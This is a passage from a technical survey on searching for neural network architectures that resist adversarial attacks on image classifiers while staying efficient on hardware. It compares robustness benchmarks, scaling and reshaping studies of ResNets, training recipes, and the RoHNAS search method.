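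In the table, 408 cells contain two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, so they have the same number of parameters. Their convolutions also need the same number of multiplications, because every edge in a cell works on feature maps of the same size. Averaged over all attacks and budgets, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%, so layout alone can nearly double this measure. The average includes budgets too small to change many answers, so it is weak evidence of how the cells handle strong attacks. A search for accuracy would also probably have rejected the cells at the bottom of the range.

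The best of the 408 architectures mostly place their two convolutions one after the other. None of the top 20 has a convolution on the edge directly from the cell's input to its output, where a single convolution seems to make the network more sensitive. On a device that can run parallel branches at the same time, stacked convolutions may take longer than parallel ones, even when both require the same amount of arithmetic.

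Across the whole search space, cells with more convolution weights were generally more robust, but Jung and colleagues found exceptions even close to the best cells. In the cell with the highest clean accuracy, replacing the 3×3 convolution between the second and third nodes with average pooling reduced the number of parameters and improved robustness, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

They then used the table to test whether a robustness objective helps a search. Each search could look up 300 networks, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. The figures below are for local search on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 1/255.

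| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% | 69.6% |
| Search guided by FGSM accuracy | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% | 69.5% |
| Best in the space on each measure | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 73.6% |

The robustness objective raised accuracy under PGD by seven points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The result was still ten points below the best possible under PGD and 31 points below it under AutoPGD. Each figure in the last row may come from a different network, so the network that best resists AutoPGD could classify clean images poorly.

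The dataset also provides a check on the argument about smoothness. Jung and colleagues measured how strongly each network's output responds to small changes in the input, and how sharply its loss surface curves. Both measures predicted robustness well for FGSM and for small budgets, but poorly for strong attacks with larger budgets. At small budgets, smoother networks tended to be more robust, contrary to the explanation by Pang and colleagues. This does not refute that explanation, because Pang and colleagues used a different search space.

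### Every cell after adversarial training

Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with adversarial training to produce NAS-RobBench-201, the dataset discussed above. They trained the networks against an attack with a budget of 8/255, then tested each one with FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

Architecture still affected robustness, with accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranging from about 40% to 70% across most of the space. The rankings were also much more consistent across datasets than after normal training. Cells that were robust on CIFAR-10 tended to be robust on CIFAR-100 and the reduced version of ImageNet too. In the normally trained networks, Jung and colleagues had found almost no correlation between datasets in the rankings under the multi-step attacks, and sometimes a negative one.

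Adversarially trained networks that were more accurate under PGD attack were usually more accurate on ordinary corrupted images too. Wu and colleagues tested 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, at the highest severity. Accuracy under PGD at 3/255 had a rank correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on 14 of them. For the other, reduced contrast, the correlation was −0.56.

### Why the two tables disagree

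Accuracy under PGD after normal training has a rank correlation of only 0.382 with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues conclude that a cell chosen from the earlier table may not be robust once it is adversarially trained. Their list of the ten most robust cells on CIFAR-10 shares none with the same list for normally trained networks. The best cell averages about 60% over the FGSM and PGD tests in the new table and about 31% in the old one.

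Most of the disagreement probably comes from the strength of the attack. With a budget of 8/255, PGD reduces the accuracy of almost any normally trained network to nearly zero, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. It can even place a useless network above an excellent one. A network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class is right 10% of the time, and no attack can reduce that, so it would rank above an excellent network that PGD had reduced to 1%.

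Correlations within the normally trained networks fit this explanation. Their accuracy under PGD at 8/255 correlates at only 0.322 with their clean accuracy and at 0.487 with their accuracy under FGSM.

Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy after normal training both predict robustness after adversarial training well, as the earlier table of correlations showed. If scores under the strong attack predicted it badly mainly because adversarial training rewards different architectures, these two scores should predict it badly too. Normal training evidently preserves most of the information about which cells will do well, and scores under the strong attack lose it. Jung and colleagues did gain seven points with a robustness objective, but on undefended networks and under an attack with one-eighth of the usual budget.

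Wu and colleagues also give a theory of what determines performance after adversarial training. It concerns very wide networks and a training loss that puts weight $1-\beta$ on clean images and $\beta$ on attacked ones. The neural tangent kernel for this mixture is

$$K_{\text{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar{K} + \bar{K}^{\top}\big) + \beta^2 \hat{K},$$

where $K$ compares clean images with one another, $\hat{K}$ compares attacked images, and $\bar{K}$ compares clean images with attacked ones. For a network with $L$ layers and $N$ training examples with labels $y$, the error on new clean images is at most of order $L\sqrt{y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y/N}$, plus a term that shrinks as $N$ grows and ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on robust error has the same form, but its kernel uses attacked images and images attacked a second time. A larger smallest eigenvalue lowers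 either bound, which is the reason for using kernel scores to rank untrained networks. The theorem requires the width to exceed a threshold, however, so it has little to say about networks small enough for a phone.

### How much a robustness objective adds

In the local-search trials described earlier, guiding the search by clean accuracy instead of PGD accuracy lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points. The search algorithm mattered more than the objective, since random search scored one point lower than local search when both searches optimised PGD accuracy.

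Both versions of local search still looked up results for adversarially trained networks, whereas an ordinary hardware-aware search would use normally trained ones. Such a search could still find a robust cell without measuring robustness. Cell 13714, for example, has the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the normally trained table and, assuming that both datasets use the standard numbering, is also among the ten most robust cells after adversarial training. Those ten differ by less than about one point in average robust accuracy.

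The best cells are almost tied, so a few tenths of a point can move a cell many places in the ranking, and a search that picks the wrong one loses very little. This weakens one reason Wu and colleagues give for searching for robustness directly, which is that clean and robust rankings agree less among the best cells.

In this search space, a robustness objective adds almost nothing if the selected architecture receives adversarial training and resource use is not limited. Researchers working on hardware-aware search could therefore fairly say they had little to gain from attacking candidate architectures during the search.

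The result may not hold for larger images or for networks that vary in depth and width. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a small number of architectures and no vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks. The absence of hardware limits is a more serious restriction for a joint search. The most robust cells consist mostly of 3×3 convolutions, which need nine times as many weights and multiplications as 1×1 convolutions. The ten best cells usually have a 3×3 convolution on every edge except the one from input to output, where a skip connection does better. A limit on latency would rule out many of these cells.

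Wu and colleagues grouped the cells by how many edges the "zeroize" operation removes and reported the most robust cell in each group. This gives a rough indication of how robustness varies with the number of edges removed.

| Edges removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (8/255) | Loss under PGD compared with no edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% | – |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% | 0.3 points |
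| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% | 3.8 points |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% | 16.4 points |

Removing two of the cell's six edges reduces robustness only slightly, but removing four reduces it severely. Clean accuracy falls in a similar way, so removing edges does not seem to harm robustness in particular. The number of edges is a crude measure of hardware efficiency, however, because removing a 3×3 convolution saves a lot of arithmetic and removing a skip connection saves almost none. Neither saving shows how many milliseconds faster the network would run on a phone.

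### Adding the cost of each cell

HW-NAS-Bench, the hardware dataset by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier in connection with lookup tables, already gives the latency of every cell in NAS-Bench-201 on six devices. Li and colleagues measured latency on an embedded GPU, a Raspberry Pi 4, an Edge TPU and a Pixel 3 phone. They used simulators and design tools to estimate it for Eyeriss (a specialised accelerator) and an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip). The dataset also has energy figures for the embedded GPU, Eyeriss and the FPGA.

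Joining this dataset to NAS-RobBench-201 would give a latency, a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy for every distinct cell. The join makes sense because adversarial training changes the weights of a network but not its operations, so on most devices latency stays the same. (A chip that skips zeros is an exception, since different weights can produce different numbers of zeros.)

HW-NAS-Bench and NAS-RobBench-201 cover the same cells, but only HW-NAS-Bench includes duplicate labels. Jung and colleagues published a file that links every label to its distinct version. Two labels for the same computation can differ in latency if a compiler fails to remove a redundant operation, so it makes sense to use the fastest label in each group.

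A researcher then picks a device and removes every cell that another cell dominates. Comparing the cells on three objectives takes at most about 42 million pairwise comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly without training any networks. The remaining cells form the exact joint Pareto front for that device, subject to measurement noise. Each device needs its own front because, as Li and colleagues found, the best networks for one device can perform poorly on another.

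The joined table would also measure the value of a joint objective under a cost limit. Let $R(a)$ be the robust accuracy of cell $a$ after adversarial training, $\text{Acc}(a)$ its clean accuracy after normal training and $\tau(a)$ its latency. For a latency limit $T$, a hardware-aware search without a robustness objective would ideally choose

$$a_C(T) = \arg\max_{a:\,\tau(a)\le T} \text{Acc}(a).$$

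The robustness that it gives up is

$$\Delta(T) = \max_{a:\,\tau(a)\le T} R(a) \;-\; R\big(a_C(T)\big).$$

For a very generous limit, the result for cell 13714 suggests that $\Delta(T)$ is about a point or less. Its value for strict limits is unknown and important. If it stayed near zero, engineers could continue to search for fast, accurate networks and leave robustness to training. If it grew to several points, searches that ignore attacks would be discarding networks that are equally fast and clearly more robust. The spread that Jung and colleagues found among cells of equal size makes a difference of several points possible, but it comes from normally trained networks, so it cannot show whether the difference is that large.

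Researchers have used parts of this combination. *Multi-Objective Hardware Aware Neural Architecture Search using Hardware Cost Diversity* (2024) describes a search that combines hardware-efficiency figures from HW-NAS-Bench with clean accuracies from NAS-Bench-201. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) uses Jung and colleagues' robustness figures as the target for low-compute scores to predict. *Multi-Predict* (2023) lists two more collections of latency data for the same cells, one covering seven hardware platforms and the other six devices.

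A joint front would have the weaknesses of both datasets. The hardware figures for Eyeriss and the FPGA are estimates. The Edge TPU's compiler converts each network to a more compressed format before it runs, but the robust accuracies are for unconverted networks. The front would also cover only changes inside a cell, whereas designers who need a faster network usually start by reducing its depth, width or numerical precision.

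## Experiments that change a network's size, shape or precision

Every network in the NAS-Bench-201 tables has the same skeleton, so the tables cannot show how making a network shallower or narrower affects its robustness. Several teams have tested this by giving networks of different sizes and shapes the same adversarial training.

### The early finding on capacity

The belief that robust networks must be large owes much to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established PGD as the basis for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, with two filters in its first convolution, four in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer. They then doubled all three numbers repeatedly. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

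Even the small networks learned to recognise digits with normal training, but after PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks trained successfully with PGD, and the larger the network, the lower its loss on attacked images. The network that Mądry and colleagues finally used was 16 times as wide as the smallest at every layer. It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack.

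They explain this with a picture of the decision boundary. A straight line can separate two sets of points but still cut through the small square around each point, which contains every change an attacker is allowed to make to it. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend more, so the network needs more capacity to represent it.

On CIFAR-10 they compared only two networks, a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The wide one reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), concludes more generally that "we really need a high-capacity model". The failures on MNIST only weakly support so broad a conclusion, because a network with two and four filters is far smaller than almost anything an architecture search for phones would consider. They show that adversarial training needs a network of some minimum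 size, but not how much robustness a designer gains by going from 10 million parameters to 40 million.

### How much robustness extra size adds

Gambella and colleagues put the gain from replacing ResNet-18 with WideResNet-28-10 at about 5%. Their parameter counts match those in *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced RobNet. Guo and colleagues trained both networks with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and measured a much smaller gain. The last column below divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

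| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Under 100-step PGD | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.7% | 47.5% | 57% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.4% | 45.1% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 79.2% | 45.4% | 57% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.4% | 46.9% | 54% |

WideResNet-28-10 has 3.27 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, and its accuracy was 1.8 points higher under PGD and 3.8 points higher under FGSM. Its clean accuracy was eight points higher, so it lost a larger share of its correct answers under attack than ResNet-18 did. DenseNet-121, the smallest network in the table, was the most robust.

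The 5% figure may come from a different comparison. Guo and colleagues claim that RobNet beats hand-designed networks by about five points. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which wide ResNets scored three to five points higher than ordinary ones.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of size. They compared five wide ResNets that had the same depth and the same relative widths of their parts but different overall widths, and gave all five the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

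| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.6% | 50.9% | 63% |
| 4.27 | 84.3% | 54.1% | 64% |
| 17.05 | 87.0% | 55.0% | 63% |
| 38.33 | 87.7% | 55.3% | 63% |
| 68.12 | 88.1% | 55.4% | 63% |

A 64-fold increase in parameters raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points. The first quadrupling accounted for 3.2 of those points, and the last, from 17 to 68 million parameters, for only 0.4. The share of correct answers that survived the attack hardly changed, so extra size improved robust accuracy in this experiment mostly by making the network right more often before the attack.

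The network with 1.07 million parameters also trained without collapsing. The minimum workable size for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget must therefore be below about a million parameters, at least for a well-shaped network.

### Where the parameters go

Huang and colleagues reached that shape by studying WideResNet-34-10, a common choice in research on defences, which has three stages of five residual blocks each. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in each stage and adversarially trained all 125 combinations.

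Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy under PGD varied by about six points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and used about half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th.

Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Reducing width had much the same effect. Lowering the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 raised accuracy under PGD attack from about 52% to 55%, but removing that stage entirely left accuracy about two points below the standard design's.

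Narrowing the last stage of WideResNet-34-10 saves much more storage than computation. It cuts the parameters by 63%, from 46 to 17 million, but the multiply-accumulates by only about 28%, from 6.7 to 4.8 billion. Each stage of a wide ResNet has twice as many channels as the one before, on feature maps half as high and half as wide. A typical block in the last stage therefore has 16 times as many weights as one in the first, but applies each weight at one-sixteenth as many positions. As a result, the last stage of WideResNet-34-10 contains about 76% of the parameters but does only about a third of the multiplications.

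In these experiments, the harmful parameters were the ones in late layers. The result therefore also counts against adding parameters there, a shortcut that the law of robustness seemed to allow.

Huang and colleagues offer a different bound to explain why. For a fully connected network with $n$ layers of widths $h_0, \dots, h_n$, whose weights in layer $j$ are random with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected Lipschitz constant satisfies

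$$L(f) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

The right-hand side grows with every added layer or unit unless the weights shrink to compensate. This is consistent with the law of robustness, because that law sets a minimum for trained networks, while this formula gives a maximum for networks with random weights.

The measurements support the explanation only in part. Shrinking the last stage lowered the measured Lipschitz constant of the whole network and raised robustness. Shrinking the second stage also lowered the constant, but robustness fell. A lower constant helps only if the network keeps enough capacity to classify the images, and the formula doesn't indicate how much capacity is enough.

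Guo and colleagues studied the layout inside the cells instead. They sampled 1,000 architectures from an adversarially trained supernet, fine-tuned each for three epochs and attacked them. Cells with more connections were more robust, partly because extra connections in this search space often add convolutions and so make the network larger. At small and medium computational budgets, networks were also more robust when more of their convolutions linked one node to the next instead of skipping ahead. This agrees with Jung and colleagues' finding that the most robust cells of a given size tend to stack their convolutions.

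### Better shapes for the same arithmetic

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared network shapes at a fixed number of operations, which is closer to what a hardware-aware search limits. (The 2021 paper has a different lead author.) The researchers adversarially trained 343 networks that differed in depth and 512 that differed in width. Robustness did not correlate strongly with total depth or total width, but it did depend on how depth and width were distributed across stages.

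They derived a rule for allocating a given budget from the best networks. The three stages get blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. The total number of blocks and the sum of the width factors are in the ratio 7:3, which makes the network deeper and narrower than usual. Robustness rose as they shifted more of the budget to depth, until depth made up about 70% of the combined total, and then fell quickly.

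They also redesigned the residual block. The new block narrows the features before its main convolution, widens them afterwards, and splits that convolution into smaller ones, some of which feed into others. They called the resulting networks RobustResNets. The table compares these with standard wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. All the networks were trained in the same way with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

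| Operations (billions), wide / Robust | Wide ResNet parameters | Robust accuracy | RobustResNet parameters | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 / 5.1 | 36.5M | 51.7% | 19.2M | 54.4% | 2.8 points |
| 9.6 / 10.8 | 66.5M | 52.0% | 39.0M | 55.5% | 3.5 points |
| 18.6 / 19.9 | 128M | 52.6% | 75.9M | 55.8% | 3.2 points |
| 38.8 / 39.4 | 267M | 52.8% | 147M | 56.3% | 3.5 points |

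Going from the smallest wide ResNet to the largest multiplies the arithmetic by 7.5 and raises robustness by 1.1 points. Changing the shape of the smallest wide ResNet raises robustness by 2.8 points, with slightly less arithmetic and about half the parameters. The smallest RobustResNet is more robust than the largest wide ResNet, which has 14 times as many parameters.

At the smallest budget, the scaling rule alone, applied to ordinary blocks, produced a network more robust than the largest wide ResNet. At the largest budget, the new block alone raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.8% to 60.5%. Adding the scaling rule left that accuracy about the same, at 60.3%, but cut the number of parameters from 270 million to 147 million.

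The 2021 design's advantage is also smaller when networks are compared by operations instead of parameters. When both were trained with TRADES, WRN-34-R, the largest network in Huang and Wang's scaling test, scored 1.6 points higher under AutoAttack than a standard wide ResNet with about as many parameters. But WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations, compared with 9.6 billion for the standard network. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' measurements, its lead over a standard network that needs 18.6 billion operations is 0.6 points. A search that limits parameters could therefore pick the 2021 design and double the network's running time.

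On ImageNet, both size and shape matter more. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, worked mainly with ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters. They summarised the shape of a network with $n$ stages by $r$, the average ratio of a stage's width $W$ (in channels) to its depth $D$ (in blocks), leaving out the last stage:

$$r = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\dots+\frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\right).$$

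ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. Randomly sampled networks were most robust between 7.5 and 13.5, so Peng and colleagues lowered the ratio to about 9. Their version has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, which again leaves little depth at the end. They then made three more changes and measured accuracy after each, under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255:

| Cumulative change to ResNet-50 | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy under PGD |
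|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 30.6% |
| Deeper and narrower | 25.8 | 33.9% |
| Later downsampling of the input and a wider first layer | 25.9 | 34.9% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation modules | 26.2 | 36.4% |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU | 26.2 | 39.7% |

A squeeze-and-excitation module averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels. With longer adversarial training, the finished network reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 42.0% for a plain wide ResNet with 127 million parameters. Reshaping the small network thus raised accuracy more than a fivefold increase in size did.

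Some of these components had different effects in other studies. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation modules lowered robustness on CIFAR-10, and fixed this by adding a skip connection around each module. Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to a setting that controls how far the module compresses the channel averages, because stronger compression lowered robustness in their own tests on a wide ResNet. Huang, Lu and colleagues also found that smooth activations helped only with longer, more elaborate training, and that ReLU was usually better with basic training.

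The savings may also differ on a device. Squeeze-and-excitation adds few parameters and little arithmetic, yet Zhang and colleagues measured a great change in one block's running time on a vision processor from a similar channel-rescaling module. A deep, narrow network has more layers to run one after another, so a chip built for parallel work may run it more slowly than a shallow, wide network with the same operation count. Later downsampling keeps feature maps large for longer, which uses more memory. None of the three shape studies bases its comparisons on measured latency.

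### When the training recipe changes the ranking

The same network's accuracy under attack varies widely with training. WideResNet-28-10 had 47.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD in Guo and colleagues' experiments, while Huang, Lu and colleagues measured 55.9% with their TRADES recipe. That difference of almost nine points is larger than any architectural gain on CIFAR-10 described above.

Changing the recipe can also reverse a comparison between architectures. Guo and colleagues found RobNet-large-v2, with 33 million parameters, 3.4 points more robust than WideResNet-28-10 under 20-step PGD. In the later experiments, RobNet-large-v2 was 3.1 points less robust under the same attack and 4.2 points less robust under AutoAttack. A search that uses one recipe may therefore select an architecture whose advantage disappears under another.

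Peng and colleagues tested their design with several recipes. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-28-10 and a reshaped version with about the same number of parameters:

| Training recipe | Standard | Reshaped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.5% | 52.0% | 3.5 points |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 52.1% | 0.3 points |
| MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images | 50.3% | 50.8% | 0.5 points |
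| One million generated images added | 61.7% | 65.1% | 3.5 points |

The generated images come from a diffusion model, and training on them improved the standard network by about ten points over the best other recipe. With them, the reshaped network also matched a standard one seven times its size, which reached 65.0%. But when Peng and colleagues trained that larger design on 50 million generated images, reshaping it added only 0.4 points. They describe the gains on CIFAR as consistently one to three points, but the gains in the second and third rows of the table are smaller.

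Increasing a network's size also helps more when there is more training data. Growing from 37 to 267 million parameters added 1.7 points with standard adversarial training and 3.4 points with a million generated images. This may explain why researchers disagree about capacity, since extra parameters help little when a large network trains repeatedly on the same 50,000 images.

Valentim and colleagues object that adversarial training in shape studies like these hides what the architecture itself contributes, and that most of the studies examine only residual networks. The focus on residual networks limits how far the rules extend, although Huang, Wang and colleagues did find small gains from shrinking the last stages of other designs, including a network found by DARTS. The objection about adversarial training matters less to an engineer who intends to use it anyway, because that engineer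 needs to know how well the architecture and the training work together.

### Trading a larger network for longer training

If size and data both matter, a designer can use more of one to save on the other. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated the exchange rate. They adversarially trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million generated images. For images of a given quality, one of their fitted formulas has the form

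$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is a loss that mixes clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In their fits, worse images raise both $B$ and $E$.

Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, where $N$ is the size of the network and $D$ is the size of the dataset. The $N$ that minimises the loss for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the optimal $D$ grows as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times as much compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and the dataset a little more than three times as large.

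By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large for the data it was trained on. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute, reached 71.6% and used less than a third as many operations to classify each image.

A team can also go below the optimal size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half that size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Since compute depends on the product of size and data, the smaller network must train on about 2.2 times as many images. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that will run on many phones, because the team trains it once while every phone runs the smaller network. The estimate also suggests that searches that train all candidates on the same number of images are biased against small networks,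 because extra training could close the gap with larger ones.

Size still helped the most robust networks. The best network in the study reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024, after training on 500 million images. Its depth and width imply about 366 million parameters. It scored 2.1 percentage points higher than the 79-million-parameter network, with 4.6 times the parameters and much more training.

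Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited high-quality data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. This is a long extrapolation from experiments that used a little over $10^{22}$ operations in total, and it assumes wide ResNets and current training methods.

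The test images may account for part of the ceiling on robust accuracy. Three members of the research team examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Using their own answers and GPT-4's, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. Some were ambiguous, and others looked convincingly like something else. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The panel was small and had a stake in the result, but the finding suggests that a larger network may not be able to recover all the missing accuracy.

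### Pruning and lower precision

Designers also compress networks by pruning weights or channels, or by quantising weights to fewer bits. The experiments above change a network's dimensions before training, so they cannot show at what sparsity or bit width robust accuracy begins to fall. Shrinking the last stage resembles pruning its channels, but a pruned network can keep weights from a larger, adversarially trained one. Starting from those weights might avoid the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw in very small networks.

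Compression also makes robustness harder to evaluate. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A naive PGD attack on a quantised network may fail because it has no useful gradient, even if the network is as easy to fool as the full-precision version. A fair test would use attacks suited to the rounding, along with attacks that need no gradients, such as Square.

Results from image models are a poor guide to how compression affects language models. A quantised language model may still answer questions correctly but have become more or less willing to refuse harmful requests. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not measure refusals, so anyone compressing a language model has to test them separately.

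### A cost at the frontier and slack below it

The shape experiments show that standard wide ResNets could be made both more efficient and more robust, at least when efficiency is measured in operation counts. In Huang and Lu's comparison, the smallest RobustResNet uses 87% less arithmetic than the largest wide ResNet and is 1.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

Once that slack is gone, robustness again increases with size. The largest RobustResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.9 points higher than the smallest's, but it uses 7.7 times the arithmetic. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues' reshaped networks gain 4.8 points of robust accuracy when their parameters increase from 26 to 104 million. Clean accuracy also rises, by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on ImageNet. Much of the benefit of larger networks is therefore better classification in general, which hardware-aware search already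 balances against hardware demands.

These figures don't establish the true frontier, because a better shape may still exist at every size. They also measure efficiency by parameters and operations rather than latency. If the deep, narrow networks that resist attacks best are slow on a particular chip, some of the room for improvement will disappear there, and a search that measures latency on that chip would have to find a different shape.

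## Searches that optimise efficiency and adversarial robustness together

RoHNAS comes closest to optimising hardware efficiency and adversarial robustness together. It scores each candidate network on its accuracy under attack and on the energy, latency and memory it would need on one particular chip. The other joint methods mostly limit the number of parameters or operations instead. Few of the published accuracies are directly comparable, because researchers train and attack their networks differently.

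### A search with a model of the chip

The search space in *RoHNAS* includes ordinary convolutional networks and capsule networks. A capsule network groups its neurons into vectors called capsules. The neurons in a capsule encode spatial information, and the vector's length gives the probability that the thing it represents is present. A procedure called dynamic routing can repeatedly adjust the connections between two layers of capsules to give more weight to capsules that confidently predict the same result.

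RoHNAS motivates its search with a small CIFAR-10 test of four existing networks, attacked with a very weak form of PGD. The small LeNet needed little memory but was easy to fool, while ResNet-20 was larger and more robust. DeepCaps, a capsule network, was more robust than ResNet-20 and needed less memory.

Each candidate in the search is a list that specifies every layer's type, input and output sizes, kernel and stride. Kernels can be 3×3, 5×5 or 9×9, and a layer can have up to 64 channels.

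The hardware is CapsAcc, an accelerator designed for capsule networks, with a clock period $T$ of 3 nanoseconds. It loads weights into a grid of processing elements in groups. If layer $l$ has $w_l$ weights and each of its outputs is a sum of $s_l$ products, the number of groups is

$$g_l = \left\lceil \frac{w_l}{16 \cdot \min(16, s_l)} \right\rceil.$$

A full group holds 256 weights, but a 3×3 convolution on a single-channel MNIST image sums only nine products per output, so each group holds 144. The layer therefore needs about 1.8 times as many groups as it would if each were full, an increase that does not show up in an operation count.

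The estimated latency is $T$ times the total number of clock cycles. The published formula for each layer's cycles is $c_l = w_l\,g_l + f_l$, where $f_l$ counts the feature maps that share a weight. This formula probably contains a mistake, because read literally it gives a layer with 100,000 weights a latency of about 117 milliseconds, 26 times the latency reported for a complete network. The team probably meant the first factor to be the number of cycles needed to load a group of weights, which they list among the chip's parameters.

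The model estimates energy by adding the energy that the grid uses over this time to the energy of memory accesses. It estimates memory by counting the weights. The team checked the model against an implementation of one capsule network on CapsAcc. The latency and memory estimates were accurate, but the energy estimate was about 25% too low. They argue that this does not affect the search because the model underestimates every candidate similarly, but a check on one network cannot establish that.

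The search uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for optimising several objectives. It starts with ten random networks and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round it creates ten more networks by joining the first part of one parent's layer list to the second part of another's. It also occasionally changes a single setting, such as a kernel size or a skip connection.

NSGA-II then sorts the 20 networks into successive Pareto fronts by setting the first front aside, finding the front of the remaining networks, and so on. It keeps ten networks, starting from the first front. If a front has more networks than there are places left, the algorithm keeps those whose scores differ most from their neighbours', which preserves a range of trade-offs. One run evaluates at most 210 networks.

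The search optimises accuracy under PGD attack, rather than clean accuracy, along with energy, latency and memory. To save time, it trains each CIFAR-10 candidate for only ten epochs. The team then trains the networks on the final Pareto front for 300 epochs. They describe no adversarial training at either stage.

The 2,000 GPU-hours mentioned earlier (about 83 GPU-days) covered more than 900 networks on three datasets, or about 2.2 GPU-hours per network. At that average, one run of 210 networks would take about 19 GPU-days. Comparing all 83 GPU-days with NASCaps's single day may therefore overstate how much compute robustness added to one search. Training and attacking the final networks took another 8,000 GPU-hours.

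### What the 86.07% measures

One RoHNAS network for CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 86.07%, an energy use of 38.63 millijoules, a latency of 4.47 milliseconds and a memory footprint of 11.85 MiB. The team describe the 86.07% only as "accuracy". *HARNAS* (Marchisio, Mrazek and colleagues, 2022), the workshop version of the same work, repeats the number and the wording.

The figure is probably robust accuracy. The team read it from a plot of how the fully trained networks performed under PGD, and the survey by Gambella and colleagues lists it as robust accuracy. However, the team do not call it "adversarial accuracy", their term for accuracy on attacked images, which is some evidence against this reading.

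Even if the figure is robust accuracy, the attack was extremely weak. To choose its strength, the team ran PGD on networks from NASCaps and looked for the perturbation budget that roughly halved their accuracy. This is sensible, because an attack that fools almost none or almost all of the candidates does little to show which are more robust. But the budget for CIFAR-10 was only 0.0003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1/105 of the usual 8/255 and less than a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store.

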